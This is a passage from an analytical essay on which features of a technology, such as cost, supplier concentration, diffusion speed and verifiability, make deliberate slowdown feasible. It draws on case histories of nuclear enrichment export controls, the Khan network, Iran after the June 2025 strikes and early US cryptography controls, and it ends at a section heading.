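# Which Features of a Technology Make Deliberate Slowdown Feasible or Futile

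## What it means to slow a technology, and the features that may decide it

Deliberate slowdown is a chosen policy that makes a technology's discovery, spread or use happen later than it otherwise would. Governments have pursued it through export licences, treaties, secrecy rules and bans on research. Companies have refused sales, and scientists have agreed among themselves to hold off on certain experiments. The results differ a great deal. Controls on nuclear fuel, cryptography, synthetic DNA and small drones met different obstacles, and the same choice now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Politics explains some of the difference in results. Some may also come from features of the technologies themselves: what they cost to make, how many suppliers sell the necessary parts, how quickly the necessary skills spread, and how well an outsider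 can see what someone is doing with them.

### Discovery, spread and use

A policy aimed at discovery tries to postpone the first working version, for instance by cutting off research money. A policy aimed at spread tries to keep an existing technology from new actors. Britain tried this in the early nineteenth century by banning exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad anyway (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, *The future of AI is already written*, 2025). A policy aimed at use restricts what people do with a technology without taking away their knowledge or equipment. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states keep developing and stockpiling them.

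Much recent writing on arms control leans towards regulating how technologies are used rather than whether they are developed. Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies without limiting their development. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), similarly suggest monitoring how states use a technology when nobody can monitor its development. They acknowledge that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

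A second distinction is who has to slow down. In a policy of denial, one side keeps the technology and withholds it from rivals. This depends on controlling something the rivals need, and it gives them a reason to build a replacement. A general slowdown requires everyone to hold back, including whoever proposed it, and depends on each party's confidence that the others are complying. Real arrangements can mix the two. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states coordinate their nuclear sales, targets outsiders, but its members also give up revenue and the option of arming an ally. Vaynman and Volpe point out in their appendix that the seller is the one who breaks such a deal, not the state acquiring the technology.

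Either kind is better judged by delay than by prevention, because almost any technology that someone wants badly enough will arrive somewhere eventually. The delay is the date an actor got the technology minus the date that actor would have got it without the policy. Analysts can't observe the second date, so they have to estimate it from the actor's earlier schedule or from similar actors the policy did not affect, and the estimate is often rough.

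How much delay is enough depends on the harm. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), contrasts ozone-destroying chemicals, where a rule that is sometimes broken may be enough, with a hypothetical self-replicating machine, where a single breach could be terminal. He doubts that states can prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thinks they can affect the rate at which technologies develop, and perhaps the order. He wants them to use that power to get defences in place before the weapons they defend against. On this view, a five-year delay is worth little unless people use it to develop defences, such as a vaccine or a detector, before it ends.

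### Cost, concentration and speed

Capital intensity is how much money and fixed equipment a producer needs before it can make a technology. One can measure it by the price of the smallest plant that turns out a usable product, the years it takes to build that plant, or the share of fixed equipment in total cost. High capital intensity limits the number of possible producers and requires large buildings that others can notice. Conversely, Bostrom argues that a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult for technologies "that do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants". The same cost may stop a small group but barely hinder a rich state. With some technologies, such as software, the first copy can be expensive while later copies cost almost nothing, so the expense keeps others from having the technology only until the files get out.

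Supply-chain concentration is how few firms or countries supply a necessary input. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all suppliers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market split equally among four firms scores 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores the maximum, 100² = 10,000. Squaring gives extra weight to large suppliers, so four firms with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent score 5,200, close to the 5,000 for two equal firms. The score also depends on whether shares are counted by firm or by country. Three equal firms score about 3,333, but if all three are in one country, the score by country is 10,000 and one government can give orders to all of them.

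A chokepoint is an input that users cannot do without or soon replace, and that few enough suppliers provide for someone to withhold or meter it. A high HHI indicates only the second condition, because it measures how concentrated sales are today, not what buyers would do if sales stopped. They might turn to a supplier outside the control (export lawyers call this foreign availability), switch to a different input, or make their own. Barnett and colleagues use nuclear power as an example of substitution, saying it was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams also heat homes. If a monopolist's machine saves its customers a tenth of their costs over the next best method, cutting them off raises their costs by about a ninth but does not stop their work. The HHI therefore needs to be paired with an estimate of the time and money a determined buyer would need to find a substitute,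 which is much harder to obtain. That estimate also indicates how long the chokepoint will last, since a monopoly that takes a rival fifteen years to copy gives its owner far longer to restrict supply than one that takes two.

Diffusion speed is how quickly the ability to make or use a technology reaches new actors. The simplest measure counts the years from the first maker to the second, the fifth and the tenth. A fuller one plots the share of possible adopters that have the technology against time. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn assembled a historical dataset of this kind across countries, but it mostly covers civilian technologies, so Vaynman and Volpe found it of limited help for weapons. Speed can also describe discovery, measured as the lag between a technology becoming feasible and someone building it. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chip designer Nvidia's revenues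 that the computing power to train a model of GPT-4's level became available around 2020, about two years before GPT-4 was trained in 2022.

The ability to make a technology and the ability to use it can spread at very different rates. Thousands of people may fly an aircraft that only a few factories can build. How fast each ability spreads depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and can't get from documents or equipment alone. Where a technology requires a lot of tacit knowledge, a stolen blueprint helps less than one might expect.

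These features tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Expensive plants mean few suppliers, and few suppliers usually mean slow diffusion. When a control on such a technology holds, any of the three could be the reason.

### What inspectors need to see, and what else they learn

Cost and concentration bear most directly on denial. A mutual limit raises a different difficulty, because each side must check the other. Vaynman and Volpe have the most developed account of when that is possible. Nearly all technology has both civilian and military applications, they observe, so "dual use" by itself explains little. They argue that two dimensions of a technology explain when each side can check the other.

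The first is distinguishability, how easily an outsider can tell a restricted use from a permitted one. Vaynman and Volpe look at four attributes:

- whether the military version differs physically from the civilian one
- whether the two follow separate paths of development
- whether their owners deploy them in different patterns
- how long it takes to convert one into the other

A battleship can be told from a cargo vessel by its guns, armour and construction, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspection to catch a violation.

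The second dimension is integration, or how deeply a technology is built into ordinary industry and military work. It depends on two attributes, the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, since cheaper technologies are used in more places. Integration determines how much sensitive information an inspection reveals. If an agreement limits armed drones, an inspector in a civilian drone factory also sees the production base for every other military drone, along with trade secrets about power systems. Widely used equipment also sits next to other sensitive equipment. An inspector in a nuclear plant, by contrast, learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

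Combining the two dimensions gives four predictions about agreements.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects, with few obstacles to checking (long-range rockets after 1970) | Intrusive inspection necessary, and tolerable (nuclear technology) |
| **Many uses** | Inspection risky, but states can mostly manage without it (aircraft, warships) | "Dead zone": inspection both necessary and intolerable (cyber weapons, satellites after 1970) |

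To test this, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every technology states have armed themselves with in the modern era. No accepted list existed, so they compiled one from earlier lists, including US government catalogues of critical technologies, and checked it against the texts of arms-control agreements from 1816 to 2010. For each technology, they followed a codebook to define it, trace its history, score it high or low on each dimension, and record what states tried to negotiate and what obstacles they met. They split a case when its score changed over time, and ended up with 24 technologies in 29 episodes.

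Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and five are neutral. The most persuasive episodes are those in which a technology moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and asked to inspect Soviet missile and space-launch sites, because the same rockets and launch pads served both programmes. The Soviet Union refused. Over the next few years it put its missiles into hardened silos, while its space launchers grew larger and stayed on well-known pads above ground. In the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped asking for inspections. Other scholars attribute this change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe respond by citing a 1971 US intelligence estimate, which concluded that missiles and space launchers had become easier to tell apart because the rockets differed.

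Arms control in space, by contrast, became harder over time. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty needed no inspectors, since early military and scientific spacecraft looked different and did different things. By the late 1970s, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armies relied on space for navigation and targeting. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration gave both of the theory's reasons. It said that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the disclosures from inspection could create "an unacceptable risk".

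The tally deserves less weight than these histories. The same two scholars defined the dimensions, scored the technologies and judged the fit. Sixteen of the 29 episodes fall in one box, for distinguishable and widely used technologies, and only two fall in the most favourable box. The scholars count motor vehicles as strong support in the dead zone, although the dataset records only that no agreement emerged, and perhaps nobody wanted one. For cyber weapons, drones and space, it records that states considered an agreement.

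Vaynman and Volpe exclude components, enabling technologies, support functions and means of production, partly because states had little reason to limit them, so their absence from treaties would make the theory look better supported than it is. This rules out semiconductors, high-performance computers and cryptography, but keeps nuclear technology, drones and biotechnology.

They also say that technology does not determine outcomes. Their claim holds other things equal, and the balance of power or domestic politics may matter more in a given case. The Biological Weapons Convention, their one case of moderate support, shows how hard it is to separate the causes. States signed it without any means of verification. Biotechnology is hard to inspect, but Daley, in *Proving the Negative* (2026), notes that negotiations on a verification protocol also broke down over commercial confidentiality,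 biodefence and export controls. The scores can also change. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe attribute the missile silos to a deliberate policy of making missiles able to survive an attack, which also happened to make them countable. They place AI in the dead zone at present, but think governments could still move military systems out of it by requiring distinct hardware or safety protocols.

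### Technologies that nobody built

A theory of agreements leaves out cases where a state or company simply stopped. Maas surveys such cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022) and finds more than most people would guess. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb was never built. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

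Maas argues that such a list is probably too short. Failed arms control leaves visible weapons behind, while a machine that was never built leaves little or no record. When states do hold back from a technology, observers also tend to conclude afterward that it would never have worked, and that states would otherwise have raced to build it. Both effects make restraint look rarer than it was.

The survey is a work in progress, and Maas calls its entries candidates. Many were not deliberate slowdowns in any useful sense. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Cost helped end work on the nuclear-powered aircraft, and bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear bomb. Maas finds that worry about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seems to have been decisive in only a few cases. He also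 lists conditions that helped states hold back on their own: long development towards uncertain benefits with nothing profitable along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He thinks all of these are weaker or absent for AI.

Barnett and colleagues take the opposite view. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They argue that technologies appear soon after their prerequisites are in place. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On this view, if one inventor holds back, another will soon make the same invention, and barriers "will only delay the inevitable". They say the apparent successes of restraint were easy cases. Nuclear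 power had substitutes. They grant that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but say it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think the proper test is a technology with unique and immediate benefits, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries went ahead with.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) replies that people have steered technology before and can do so again. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a discovery is hard to hold back once its prerequisites exist. It is much weaker evidence about spread and use, since decades may separate the second adopter from the twentieth. A critic who accepts that a technology can be delayed also accepts that a slowdown can achieve its aim. Nuclear weapons fit both views, since several states built them but most of the states that started or considered a programme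 gave it up.

The objection about demand is harder to answer. If states mainly restrain technologies they have little desire for, their policies may have changed nothing. Weak demand makes such policies look more effective than they are, while the bias Maas describes makes restraint look rarer than it is. Counting cases can't correct for both biases. Better evidence would show that someone was trying to get the technology while the control was in force, through refused orders, smuggling, or spending on developing their own version.

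For each case, we therefore ask who tried to slow what, and whether they meant to bind themselves or only their rivals. We also ask which input they acted through, how badly the other side wanted it, and how long the control held. Finally, we ask whether the control ended because of a new supplier, a substitute, the spread of knowledge, or a government that changed its mind.

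## Export controls on nuclear fuel technology

Producing fissile material is the most difficult step in making a nuclear weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). The material is either plutonium, which forms inside a working reactor and which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel, or enriched uranium. Enrichment is the industrial process that raises uranium's share of the isotope uranium-235, which is less than 1 per cent in natural uranium. A power reactor needs 3 to 5 per cent and a bomb about 90 per cent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*.

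The same plant can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons, so a state can build one openly to supply its power stations and decide later whether to make weapons material. Uranium ore is common and many countries run reactors, so exporting states have put their strictest controls on the plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. These controls aim to keep states that do not yet have such plants from acquiring them.

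### The suppliers' agreement

The suppliers began to coordinate after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states accept inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. According to McGoldrick's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, India made the device with items from Canada and the United States, exploiting ambiguous wording in its agreements with them. Other deals looked just as worrying. France was proposing reprocessing plants for Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and West Germany had signed a contract to supply Brazil with sensitive technology. Each seller had a commercial reason to impose few conditions, since a buyer who disliked them could go to another country.

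Seven suppliers met in London to agree on common terms. McGoldrick dates the first meeting to 1974, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group* dates it to November 1975. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had 15 members when it published its guidelines in 1978 and now has 48.

Under the 1978 guidelines, a buyer's government had to promise not to use the goods in any nuclear explosive. It also had to allow inspections of the goods, guard them against theft and observe limits on passing them to third countries. The sellers promised "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, but they did not agree to stop. They also did not require comprehensive safeguards, meaning inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities, not just the goods it had bought. Canada and the United States did insist on them, and Argentina and Brazil responded by giving lucrative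 contracts to suppliers that did not.

Most members also did not control dual-use goods, such as machine tools, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Iraq and Pakistan bought these goods from European and other industrial countries for their weapons programmes. In 1991 and 1992, inspectors in Iraq uncovered large quantities of equipment and materials from Western firms. The group then adopted a second set of guidelines, which listed dual-use goods in 67 categories. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, and they must consult it before approving a similar one, so members gain less by having lower standards than their competitors. The group also made comprehensive safeguards a condition of new nuclear supply. It later added a "catch-all" rule for unlisted goods that a buyer may intend to use for a nuclear explosive.

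The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a voluntary association that decides by consensus and cannot punish or expel members that break its rules. The *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* exempt contracts dated on or before 3 April 1992 from the comprehensive safeguards rule, as well as sales that are essential to the safe operation of existing plants. Russia used both exceptions to justify sales to India, and China cited a 1991 agreement to justify building more reactors in Pakistan. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the rule altogether.

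Those breaches concerned reactors and fuel. The record on enrichment and reprocessing is much better. McGoldrick, writing around 2010, finds that no member had transferred such technology since the 1970s to a state that did not already have it. France and West Germany had been ready to sell, and there were buyers, so the lack of transfers is evidence that the controls had an effect, though American pressure on particular buyers and sellers probably contributed. Members had more trouble agreeing on a formal rule. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 to ban sales to countries without full-scale plants, some members saw a threat to their commercial options, and others thought the ban would widen the divide between states with nuclear weapons and those without. Four years of argument produced only a draft, which would have required buyers to accept enrichment equipment as a "black box",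 on terms that prevent them from copying it.

### Inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, carries out the inspections that the suppliers require. Its safeguards are an accounting system in which a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the declarations against what they find on site. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the formal objective, which is the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of material from peaceful use. Inspectors have no power to stop a diversion, but timely detection gives other governments time to react.

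Export controls and inspections cover each other's gaps. Inspectors can check what happens to goods after delivery, which suppliers cannot see, but they have little reason to visit a building that the state has never declared. In that case, a supplier may still notice a strange order for parts. McGoldrick therefore wants governments to send the IAEA their records of refused exports, because a series of refused orders may indicate what a state is trying to build.

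Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, yet neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence knew the size of its secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted a model "additional protocol" that gives inspectors more authority to look for undeclared activity, but it applies only to states that accept it. Supporters wanted NSG members to sell only to countries that had accepted it, but a few members still had not agreed to this condition when McGoldrick's article was written.

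### From forty-four acres to a cafeteria

The early controls relied on the size of enrichment plants. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project considered using centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate heavier from lighter material. According to the National Security Archive at George Washington University, the project's director dropped them because they kept breaking down. The project chose gaseous diffusion instead, which was very expensive but more certain to work. Each diffusion step enriches the uranium only slightly, so the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to be enormous.

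*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) compares the Oak Ridge plant with a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp teaches nuclear engineering at MIT and once advised the US State Department on nonproliferation. In the table, the cost of Oak Ridge is the US government's approximate figure in wartime dollars. The other figures come from Kemp's article and are quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

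| | Oak Ridge diffusion plant, 1945 | Small centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | About 12,000 at the peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
| Floor area | 44 acres under one roof | A high-school cafeteria |
| Power | Nearly three times the consumption of Detroit | One diesel generator |
| Cost | About $500 million | As little as $20 million in 2014 |

The comparison slightly overstates the centrifuge's advantage. Oak Ridge was an industrial plant built to supply a large arsenal, so some of the difference comes from output rather than technique. The $20 million is also a low estimate for a working plant, and it excludes the years of failed prototypes, the uranium, and the weapon itself. Iraq spent about a billion dollars on its nuclear weapons effort in the 1980s and produced no weapons-grade uranium.

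Enriching uranium by diffusion required an enormous plant and power supply, which made it both expensive and hard to hide. The centrifuge brought the cost within reach of many more states and removed most of the outward signs. In 1960 John McCone, chairman of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a centrifuge plant would have "no effects of the operation which would easily disclose the plant". He was nearly right, though a hall full of centrifuges does give off heat, which probably helped analysts find North Korea's covert site at Kangson.

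Knowledge of centrifuges spread faster than governments could classify it, according to Kemp's history in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). Captured German and Austrian scientists helped the Soviet Union perfect a workable centrifuge in 1953. They went home in 1956 knowing how it worked, and by the end of 1957 the design had reached the United States, West Germany and the Netherlands. The US government then persuaded research programmes across the West to keep their work secret, but it had already published most of the basic information. Within a decade, nine countries had successful programmes.

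### Kemp's count of centrifuge programmes

Kemp's article is the most direct test of whether supply-side controls (policies that restrict access to a technology without changing the motive for wanting it) can still work. He examined the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and the technical demands of the machine. According to *3 Questions*, a 2014 MIT News interview with him, he and his colleagues also talked to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used formerly secret studies by the American and British governments.

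In the chapter, Kemp counts 20 countries that acquired centrifuges. Seventeen of them started with small, simple machines that export controls do not effectively restrict. Fourteen brought those machines to a standard suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. (Jenkins, reviewing the article for LobeLog, gives the number as thirteen.) Groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototypes within one to two years. Kemp concludes that technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as published information accumulated and ordinary manufacturing improved, which made countries more capable of building the same machine. He therefore thinks governments should address the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as security threats and prestige.

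This is good evidence that controls on the simple centrifuge cannot stop every state, but weaker evidence about how much they delay states. Kemp counted only countries that succeeded, leaving out those that failed or never started, so fourteen out of twenty is the share of successful states that managed alone, not the chance that a state trying alone will succeed. Kemp gives start dates for nine programmes that followed the American publications, and eight of them, in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India and Japan, had begun by 1973, before the NSG existed. Several were in rich industrial countries. Kemp also says almost all of the nine worked from the published American research, so "without foreign assistance" does not mean that they started from nothing.

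Kemp could reply that if Sweden could start on this with the tools of 1971, many developing countries can do it with today's. That is plausible for the engineering, but it is less certain that their governments can organise the engineers, which Kemp himself thinks is the hard part that remains. He names Libya and possibly Iraq as states held back by their own institutions, and says technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

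He also doesn't want to abolish the controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, he thinks they still constrain the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of routes to the bomb that do not use centrifuges. Jenkins adds that a state that has to develop everything at home must spend time finding and fixing its own mistakes. So the dispute is about how long the controls delay a state, and whether governments rely on them too much.

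### The Khan network

States do not always take the simple route, even when they can. In 1975 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, stole centrifuge plans belonging to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and Pakistan based its enrichment programme on them. Khan later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. On the usual account, this black market broke the export-control system and sped up the spread of nuclear weapons.

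Montgomery (2025), in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that Khan's network slowed its customers down. Urenco had abandoned the centrifuge design before Khan took it. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they lacked the designers' tacit knowledge, such as why they had chosen one material or dimension over another. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to build Khan's, and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to match. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's design took six years to complete, while simple designs that countries developed themselves took an average of two. Libya and Iran had the same problems. Libya bought a complete kit for an enrichment plant in 1997, but much of it was still in its packing crates when inspectors came to remove it after Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003.

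The network also exposed its customers, because they all used the same parts and an intelligence agency that learned to recognise the parts for one programme could look for them in the others. By 2000 American and British intelligence knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. By 2003 they had penetrated the network thoroughly enough to follow a cargo from the original factory to the ship *BBC China*, where officials intercepted it. Montgomery adds that knowledge of the machines later helped foreign governments sabotage Iran's programme, including with the computer virus Stuxnet.

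Some of the four-year gap probably had nothing to do with the design, because Pakistan had a weaker industrial base than most of the countries in the average. Foreign help was not always harmful. Kemp thinks experienced German engineers brought forward the dates at which South Africa and Iraq could have had a useful capability. North Korea benefited more from Khan's help than the others did. It chose a better design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium.

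Kemp and Montgomery agree on most of the facts about Pakistan but interpret them differently. Kemp thinks the black market mattered little because its customers could have managed without it. Montgomery thinks those customers went to Khan because they lacked confidence in their own industry and wanted a quick route. If he is right, a technology can be within a state's reach for years before its leaders believe it, and an attractive shortcut may keep them from finding out. Export controls made the shortcut slow and risky, but they were not responsible for the bad drawings.

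### Why bomb projects became slower

Nuclear weapons projects have become slower and less likely to succeed, the opposite of what Kemp's account of centrifuges might suggest. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans (2013) counts 17 projects in which a country's leaders clearly committed to producing the bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, three had succeeded by 2013, and those took about 17 years. If technical difficulty decided the outcome, the later projects should have been faster, because most of the early secrets were out and suppliers were easier to find.

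Hymans gives the NPT and its export bans little credit for the slowdown in nuclear weapons projects, because it was already visible in the 1970s and 1980s, when inspections were still weak. He attributes it to management. Early projects were mostly in states that let scientists make technical decisions, while many later ones were in states where the ruler interfered with everything. Differences in wealth explain little, since the countries whose projects failed had a higher average income per person when they started ($5,520) than the countries that succeeded ($3,773).

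The later projects may also have gone badly because the more capable countries had stopped starting them. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have deterred new programmes but have not been effective in halting existing ones. He argues that American legislation at that time made the threat of sanctions credible, so states that depended on the United States for trade or protection did not start programmes. The states that went ahead were insulated and inward-looking, and sanctions could hardly hurt them. Sanctions therefore appear to fail when one looks only at cases where the United States imposed them, because the threat had already dissuaded the states on which they would have worked. Miller supports this with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and studies of the South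 Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

This kind of deterrence is hard to prove, because the evidence is an absence of programmes and a state may hold back for several reasons at once. Kemp also mentions economic ties with the United States, and adds that many countries seem content with being able to build a weapon if they ever needed one. Still, Miller's and Hymans's arguments fit together well. If sanctions dissuade the well-connected states, those still pursuing weapons are likely to be isolated and badly run, so their projects will be slow even if the technology is easy.

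### A concentrated market that did not bind

Few industries have as few sellers as uranium enrichment. In the early 2020s the Russian state company Rosatom had roughly 44 per cent of world capacity. Urenco, which belongs to British, Dutch and German owners, had about 30 per cent, the China National Nuclear Corporation about 14 and the French company Orano about 12. On these rounded shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index comes to:

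HHI = 44² + 30² + 14² + 12² = 1,936 + 900 + 196 + 144 = 3,176

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The result does not depend much on the exact shares. China has been adding capacity, but if five percentage points of market share moved from Rosatom to the Chinese company, the index would still be about 2,900. Concentration is even greater for export control, because the home governments of all four companies belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If those governments acted as a single seller, the index would be close to 10,000.

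The index measures the market for power-station fuel, though, and a weapons programme has different needs. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year takes well under a thousandth of the world's commercial capacity. The programme doesn't need to match Rosatom's prices or Urenco's efficiency, and it can use poor machines as long as enough of them keep working. Instead of buying from the big four, it can build the cafeteria-sized plant. The four companies don't control the inputs for that, since Kemp finds that a basic centrifuge needs no exotic tools or materials. The market is concentrated because it is difficult to enrich uranium at commercial scale and a commercial price, so the concentration is weak evidence of how difficult it is to build a small, inefficient plant.

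The concentration of supply also gave buyers a reason to produce their own fuel. The nuclear powers had promoted reactors that are poor at producing plutonium, to keep other countries from obtaining it. Most of those reactors run on enriched uranium, which in the 1950s and 1960s countries could in practice buy only from a few weapons states, chiefly the United States and the Soviet Union. Customers resented the influence this gave sellers over their nuclear activities. The Netherlands, West Germany, Japan, Australia and others started centrifuge programmes, saying they wanted to be self-sufficient. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking new orders because it feared that demand would exceed its capacity. Kemp thinks that this strengthened the case for independence. Even when a supplier restricts sales for innocent reasons, its customers see how much they would suffer if they were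 cut off.

A concentrated market is more useful for putting pressure on buyers. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller argues that a civil nuclear programme gives a state more technical ability but also makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. A country that gets much of its electricity from imported fuel would suffer if its suppliers cut it off. They keep this leverage only while the country wants the fuel more than the bomb and believes they will go on selling. McGoldrick suggests on similar grounds that an offer to supply fresh fuel and take back the spent fuel would discourage new enrichment plants more effectively than another rule against selling them.

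### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Iran slowly got round most of these controls. Hymans dates its nuclear programme to the mid-1980s. Iran bought from Khan, suffered sabotage and sanctions, and by 2014 had some 19,000 centrifuges. An agreement in 2015 limited its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above what a power station needs. Thirty years of obstruction had delayed a bomb but had not stopped Iran from gaining the capacity to make one. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the controls and how much from Iran's engineering problems or its leaders' hesitation.

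On 13 June 2025 Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the Israeli attacks began. Most of the work of enriching that uranium to weapons grade was already done, and by the agency's usual measure it would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

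Estimates of the delay varied widely. An early assessment by American military intelligence, which leaked within days, put it at a few months. In July the Pentagon said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the damage severe but thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months. These estimates may be consistent, because rebuilding an industry with thousands of centrifuges takes years, while finishing the enrichment of an existing stockpile would take only a small plant, if Iran still had the stockpile and enough working machines.

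Nobody outside Iran could check either condition. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Some returned later in the summer, and an agreement in Cairo in September was meant to restore full access. Iran abandoned it after the United Nations sanctions of the previous decade came back into force at the end of that month. By November the agency had visited several undamaged sites but none of the three the United States had bombed. It had reported the size of the stockpile every quarter before the attacks, but had now been unable to verify it for five months.

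Satellite images were a poor substitute. In the autumn of 2025 they showed construction continuing at a deep tunnel complex near Natanz that analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. In October Grossi reported movement around the damaged sites but no sign that Iran was enriching again. Such images can reveal new tunnels, lorries and earth piled over an entrance, but they are much less likely to reveal a small hall of centrifuges inside a mountain or an ordinary factory, which was McCone's worry in 1960.

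Force therefore delayed work at the known plants but left the material untracked. It may also have changed how badly Iran wants a bomb. Twelve years before the strikes, Hymans warned that an attack could rally Iranian scientists who had been reluctant to build a bomb for their government. He was thinking of Iraq, where Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in 1981. In his account, the raid prompted Saddam Hussein to order a secret weapons programme, which Iraqi scientists at first joined enthusiastically. The programme ran for about ten years before inspectors discovered how large it was.

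## Government controls on cryptography

Cryptography scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It needs only a method and a computer, whereas even a small enrichment plant needs a building, electricity and uranium. The US government nevertheless spent about fifty years trying to slow the spread of cryptography, because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading other people's messages. It restricted exports throughout that period, tried to restrain research in the late 1970s, and from 1993 promoted a system in which federal agencies would hold copies of the keys.

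### Restraining research

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, had a near monopoly on cryptography. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an IBM design, to protect its own unclassified data, and private companies began to use it too. Meanwhile, academics at Stanford and elsewhere were inventing public-key cryptography. Internet commerce depends on this method, which lets two people who have never met set up a secret key over an open line.

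The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that an NSA employee unofficially warned a professional society of engineers that a conference talk by Martin Hellman's group at Stanford could violate export law. The law covered technical data as well as goods, and foreigners might be in the audience. Hellman's group consulted the university's lawyers and went ahead. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but the order did not last.

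Diffie and Landau write in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the government wanted the kind of power over cryptography that it had over nuclear weapons data, which are secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces them. The NSA hoped that a study group at the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research and publication. The group proposed only a voluntary review, in which authors could send their papers to the NSA for comment before publishing. The review began in 1980 as a two-year experiment and was still running in 1996. By then the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and the National Research Council found no sign of lasting harm to research.

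The NSA had little leverage over academic cryptographers, who needed no rare equipment and whose careers depended on publishing. Funding could have given it some control, and in 1980 it offered to take over all federal funding of unclassified cryptographic research from the National Science Foundation. It could then have reviewed every proposal to see whether the work should be secret. The White House decided that both agencies would continue to fund such research.

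### What each bit of a key is worth

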